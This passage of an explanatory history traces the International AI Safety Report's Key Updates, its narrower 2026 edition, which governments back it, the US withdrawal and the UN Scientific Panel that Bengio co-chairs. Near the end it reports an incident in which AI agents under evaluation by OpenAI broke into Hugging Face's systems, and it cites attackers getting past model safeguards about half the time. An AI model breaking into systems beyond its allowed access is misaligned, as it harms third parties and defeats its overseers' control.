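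Bengio dealt with this in a two-page note at the front of the *International AI Safety Report*. He wrote that the results suggested progress might stay fast or even speed up, partly because developers could now improve a model's answers by giving it more computing power for each problem. He also cited R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek had released that month, as evidence that the cost of doing this was falling. He cautioned that the results were limited, because there was no public information about how o3 performed on open-ended, real-world work. But he told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since the writers finished assessing its risks.

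Footnotes in the summary refer readers to the note, including one beside the finding that progress could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. The contributors did not change that finding. o3's results made slow progress look less likely, but they did not refute the finding, and hardly any result could have.

The Chair's authority allowed Bengio to respond to o3 in his own name within weeks. But in the note he only warned readers that parts of the rest of the report were out of date, without identifying which ones. The project later began to publish Key Updates between editions.

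### Seoul, Paris and a new government

Governments gave the report more weight at the Seoul summit than at the Paris summit. In the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the leaders of ten countries and the EU wrote that they intended to use assessments like this one "to guide and align our respective policies, where appropriate". The next day, in the summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), ministers from 27 countries and the EU noted the interim report, looked forward to the final one and resolved to work together on future reports. China had a nominee on the panel but is not listed in either statement.

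Neither text cites a finding from the report. The ministers wrote at some length about AI that might help with chemical or biological weapons or evade human oversight. The interim report had found weak evidence or open disagreement on these two risks, but the ministers were writing about what future models could do, so their statement doesn't contradict it. The report had been out for five days and is unlikely to have shaped the statement much, unless officials had worked from the drafts that their panel members saw.

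British officials were keen to claim the interim report as a success. The AI Security Institute's chair listed it in the institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), published that week, as the third of the institute's "products", after its safety tests and its testing software. The label was odd because the interim report's writers were supposed to be independent.

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Peter Kyle replaced Donelan as Secretary of State. Bengio, his scientific lead Sören Mindermann and the lead writer Daniel Privitera all stayed on the project, and the UK continued to provide the Secretariat. In January 2025 the UK government said it would do so until the countries agreed on a long-term international home for the report, and that Bengio would remain Chair for 2025.

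Ministers' tone changed. Donelan had called AI "the defining technology challenge of our time". In their foreword to the full report, Kyle and Clara Chappaz, the French minister for AI, called it "the defining opportunity of our generation". They still addressed safety, adding that nobody would adopt the technology without it, but safety had become partly a means to economic growth.

Bengio presented the full report at the École normale supérieure in Paris on 6 February, as scientists opened summit week. He warned there that the race between technology companies could be harmful, according to The Standard's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025). The leaders' meeting followed on 10 and 11 February.

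The closing statement of the AI Action Summit (2025) praises the Bletchley and Seoul summits but does not mention the report. The only scientific assessment body it names is the panel the UN was planning to set up. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries, including China and France, that signed the statement, which was the summit's main agreement. The United States did not sign, and neither did the United Kingdom, whose government had commissioned the report that was prepared for the summit.

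The omission may have had more to do with the summit than with the report. France had chosen a much wider agenda, with jobs, energy and access to AI alongside safety, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* described policymakers there as moving away from existential risk. Chappaz had also said in January that the work "must be perpetuated in the long term". But the Paris signatories did not even note the full report, though the Seoul ministers had noted the interim one, which was written in six months.

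## Later editions and the question of who backs the report

The UK had planned two publications, the interim report and the full one. In August 2024, when only the interim report was out, Pouget and colleagues wrote that the project's short initial mandate was nearing its end. They thought the UK might have to keep the project going after the Paris summit, because any successor would need time to hire staff, negotiate its terms and gain governments' support.

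The UK kept the Secretariat and Bengio stayed on as Chair. Nobody announced a deadline for finding the report a permanent host, so the two-part project became a series.

The report also got its own website. The UK government withdrew its page for the 2025 edition by Bengio and colleagues, and said that updates and future reports would appear on the new site. But the Crown still owns the 2026 edition, and enquiries about it go to a DSIT address. Nine of the 14 people in its Secretariat work for the AI Security Institute, and the other five are from Mila. A year earlier, the Secretariat had ten people, two of them from Mila.

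### Updates between editions

The o3 results had shown that a yearly report could be partly out of date on the day it appeared. Bengio responded with the Key Update, a shorter publication on whatever had changed most since the last full edition.

In the first update, published on 15 October 2025, Bengio and colleagues covered AI capabilities and their implications for risks. They found that AI had improved over the year mainly because developers had better ways of training models after the initial stage, especially by rewarding them for solving problems correctly, and less because the models were bigger. On a set of software and reasoning tasks, the best systems could now succeed half the time at work that takes a person more than two hours, up from 18 minutes a year earlier. Bengio had warned about this kind of progress in his two-page note on o3, but the update gave the writers a chance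 to assess it.

In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave another reason for publishing more often. They argued that people get used to new capabilities so quickly that it is hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast AI is improving.

The second Key Update, released on 25 November, covered technical safeguards and risk management. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 12 companies with published frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. They also reported that skilled attackers, given ten attempts, could still get past models' safeguards about half the time. According to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, Bengio wanted to give decision-makers timely information before the next full edition.

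The timing of the updates did not quite suit their purpose. The first came eight and a half months after the January 2025 edition, the second within six weeks of the first, and a full edition ten weeks later. Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl led the writing of both updates and the new edition, and in the second update they deferred societal resilience to that edition. The updates were probably in part an early release of work the team was doing anyway. They were still useful to governments making decisions that autumn, but came too late for decisions due in June.

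### The 2026 edition and its narrower scope

The second full edition came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before the AI Impact Summit in India. More than 100 experts contributed. Clare and Prunkl became lead writers. Privitera and Mindermann, who had led the work on the first edition, advised Bengio on planning until July 2025 and then became consultants.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited the edition to "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They kept misuse, malfunctions, loss of control and the effects on jobs, and added a section on human autonomy. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, and said so in a footnote. The contents list also has no section on the AI divide or the dominance of a few companies, which the earlier editions had covered. The conclusion starts on page 146, compared with page 214 in the 2025 edition.

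In his foreword, Bengio wrote that the change followed extensive consultation, and he gave two reasons for it. A rigorous review of emerging risks is especially valuable because uncertainty about them is high, and a narrower report would complement other work, including that of the UN Scientific Panel. The report also quoted the Bletchley Declaration on the particular risks at the frontier of AI. The narrower scope brought the report back towards the subject of the 2023 summit.

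Avoiding duplication is a better reason than uncertainty for the report to stop covering risks that aren't emerging. Uncertainty only explains why someone should study the emerging ones. But the UN Scientific Panel had no members when the 2026 edition appeared. Their terms began nine days later, on 12 February, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, and the panel published nothing until July. For those five months, the most recent edition to cover bias or copyright was the one from January 2025.

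The cuts also reversed some of Bengio's plans. In 2024 he had wanted more on the environment and the AI divide, and the first full edition expanded its coverage of both. The AI divide matters most to the countries furthest from the frontier. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister whose government hosted the summit, wrote in his foreword that for India and the Global South, AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. He also wrote that the edition covers the concentration of power, though no section has that title. On the day of publication, Bengio complained to Transformer that the use of AI to create monopolies or entrench politicians got less attention than it deserved.

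In return, the 2026 edition is more specific about the future. The 2025 edition had allowed for anything from slow to extremely rapid progress. For 2026 the writers used new scenarios and forecasts from the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects and studies predictions. They still concluded that progress by 2030 might plateau, continue or accelerate dramatically, but they now described what each outcome would look like.

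The report's scope narrowed, but Bengio and colleagues list more reviewers, with 30 from civil society (up from 19) and 18 from industry (up from 14). OpenAI is on the list for the first time, while the Chinese developer Zhipu, which reviewed the 2025 edition, is not.

### What "backing" means

A press release for the first Key Update, carried by PR Newswire (2025), described the report as "backed by over 30 countries and international organisations". The word "backed" could refer to at least three different acts:

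- **Nominating.** A government names someone to sit on the Expert Advisory Panel.
- **Commenting.** That person reads a draft and sends the writers feedback, which they can use or ignore.
- **Endorsing.** The government accepts the findings as correct, as governments do when they approve an IPCC summary.

Every country on the list has nominated someone. Most of the nominees presumably commented, but there is no public record of who did. The report's own process has no step for governments to endorse the findings, so none has done so through it. According to the 2026 edition's disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported its development.

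Some governments have done more than nominate experts. The UK commissioned the report and provides most of the staff, and India included it in its summit. Ministers from both countries wrote forewords to the 2026 edition, and Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called the report "an essential tool" in his. Such praise gives the report political support but does not commit the minister to any particular finding.

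The number of countries is often misreported too. The 2026 edition lists nominees from 29 countries and three international organisations (the EU, the OECD and the UN). "Over 30 countries and international organisations" is correct only as a combined total of 32, and is easily misread as more than 30 countries plus the organisations. Bengio and colleagues gave the exact figures on his website three days after publication.

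The UK government's panel list for the *International AI Safety Report*, dated 4 July 2025, included 30 countries, but Australia and the Philippines had not yet chosen their panel members. Australia later chose Liming Zhu of its national science agency, according to the Australian Government's *Second key update* (2025).

### The absence of the United States

The United States is the only country missing from the list in the 2026 edition. Its nominee on the July 2025 list was Abby Warren, a lawyer at the US Department of Commerce. The second Key Update still counted 30 countries in November, so the United States probably dropped out in the ten weeks between that update and the 2026 edition.

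Bengio confirmed on the day of publication that the United States had declined to back the new edition. He said it had given feedback on earlier versions but would not sign the final one. The Department of Commerce did not respond when a journalist asked about the decision, and the American government does not seem to have publicly explained it since.

By the definitions above, the United States nominated someone and commented on drafts. It did not endorse the findings, but no other country did either, and it had not endorsed the 2025 edition. Bengio's use of "sign" is puzzling because the procedures published in 2024 include no signing step. He probably meant that the US government would not let the writers list it as a supporter.

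If that is right, being on the list means slightly more than having nominated someone. A government can apparently decline to be listed, so the 29 on the list were at least willing to have their names in the finished report. They could still doubt many of its findings.

The United States seems more likely to have wanted less to do with international projects of this kind than to have objected to something in the text, but this is a guess from circumstances. It had refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in February 2025, and in January 2026 it left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization. The procedures also let a nominee who disliked a passage have the objection printed, a milder step that Ireland's nominee took in 2024.

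The effect on the text was small. Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology helped to write the edition or advised on it, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed it. But panel members are supposed to promote the findings at home, and the report no longer has anyone to do that inside the government of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

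### A national host or the United Nations

After a workshop in July 2024, Pouget and colleagues set out the case for each kind of host and concluded that the world needed both.

They favored something like the UK's report for its speed and focus. They also doubted that the UN could assemble a team with the same knowledge as the staff of the UK's AI Safety Institute, who had been a great help to the interim report. For a report like the UK's, independent academics would write about the risks of advanced AI at least once a year, and governments would do little more than agree on the questions. That freedom would let the academics go into technical depth and cover forecasts and scenarios, which governments would be tempted to fight over.

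The argument for the UN was that its report would have more legitimacy, because almost every country is a member, whereas only a few dozen countries, most of them rich, had taken part in the UK's process. Pouget and colleagues wanted UN member states to help produce a broad, IPCC-style report on AI's benefits and risks over a cycle of several years. They also valued the negotiation itself, because officials who had argued over the science would meet again in other talks. If the world could manage only one report, they thought a UN one was probably the most viable.

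They did not want the UN to host the narrower report as well, and rated three other possible hosts. They used "robustness" to mean the ability to keep working through political and commercial disputes.

| Possible host | Competence | Independence | Robustness | Global inclusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of national AI safety institutes | Uncertain | Mixed | Strong | Weak |
| OECD | Strong | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
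| International Science Council | Uncertain | Strong | Mixed | Strong |

The OECD had long produced yearly expert reports, but China was unlikely to take part as an equal. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body that coordinates scientific organisations, often gets its funding project by project. The network of institutes was the natural successor to the UK, and its members were on friendly terms. Those friendly relations were part of its appeal in 2024, but they look less dependable now that the United States has withdrawn its support from the existing report.

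### The UN Scientific Panel

The UN went ahead, though not in the way Pouget and colleagues had recommended. The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied. The Secretary-General put forward 40 of them, whom the General Assembly appointed in February 2026, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Members serve in a personal capacity, with no more than two from any country, and the UN does not review or approve their findings.

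This is close to the design that Pouget and colleagues had warned against. They feared that a report by scientists alone under the UN's name could water down the treatment of AI's risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The panel has some of that legitimacy because governments voted to create it and appointed its members. But no government has to accept its conclusions, so they have no more government endorsement than those of the UK's report.

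Its membership is certainly wider. IISD lists members from Russia, Iran, Pakistan, Ethiopia and Burkina Faso, none of which has a seat on Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel. It also lists two from the United States, but they do not represent the US government. The government therefore cannot end US involvement in the panel's work by withdrawing a nominee, and their presence does not show that it supports the panel. The United States took part only at working level in the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

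The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July, four months after its first meeting. The report's page lists seven subjects, including the economy, the environment, human rights and child safety, so it covers some of what the International AI Safety Report had dropped. The preliminary report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities.

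The UN panel has also been quicker than the 2024 argument assumed. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a press release of 21 September from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, introduced the panel's first thematic brief. The brief covered an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel released it unedited to have it ready for world leaders in New York. Bengio had invented the Key Update for short papers like this on fast-moving developments, and loss of control is among the emerging risks that had been reserved for his report. So the two projects overlap more than the 2026 edition suggested they would.

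### One Chair for both

On 3 March 2026, a month after the second edition came out, the UN panel's members elected Bengio as one of their two co-chairs. The other is Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio's position is weaker at the UN than in the UK's project, where he makes the final decisions, because he shares the UN post and depends on his colleagues' votes for it.

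Pouget and colleagues had suggested that the two reports share some experts, advisers or staff. People who work on both can avoid repeating work and explain any differences between the findings. Bengio is one link between the reports, and Amandeep Gill is another. Gill, the UN envoy who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, was the UN's nominee on Bengio's advisory panel in July 2025.

But Pouget and colleagues also warned against too much entanglement. A government has more reason to believe a conclusion if two separate groups of scientists reach it, but less if the same person leads both groups. The preliminary report warns that policymakers need evidence to govern AI but may get it too late to act, which is very close to the "evidence dilemma" in the 2026 edition. The idea is common, so the two groups could easily have reached it separately, but an outsider can't tell whether they did.

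Because Bengio leads both assessments, a reader who thought him too worried about AI to chair one will have the same objection to the other. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quoted him as co-chair saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But his 39 colleagues on the UN panel, including a co-chair from a different field, can restrain him in a way that nobody can under the UK's procedures.

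### The position in December 2026

By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a third edition, a permanent home for the report or any Key Update since November 2025. The first two full editions came out in January and February, so a third could still appear in early 2027. The UK's commitment to provide the Secretariat has no end date and presumably still holds.

Bengio's term as Chair is less clear. The UK government had announced him as Chair only for 2025, and the 2026 edition names him as Chair without giving a term. Nobody has publicly announced an extension, a successor or a procedure for choosing one. The UN panel members' terms run until February 2029, and the panel's next annual report is due in New York in May 2027.
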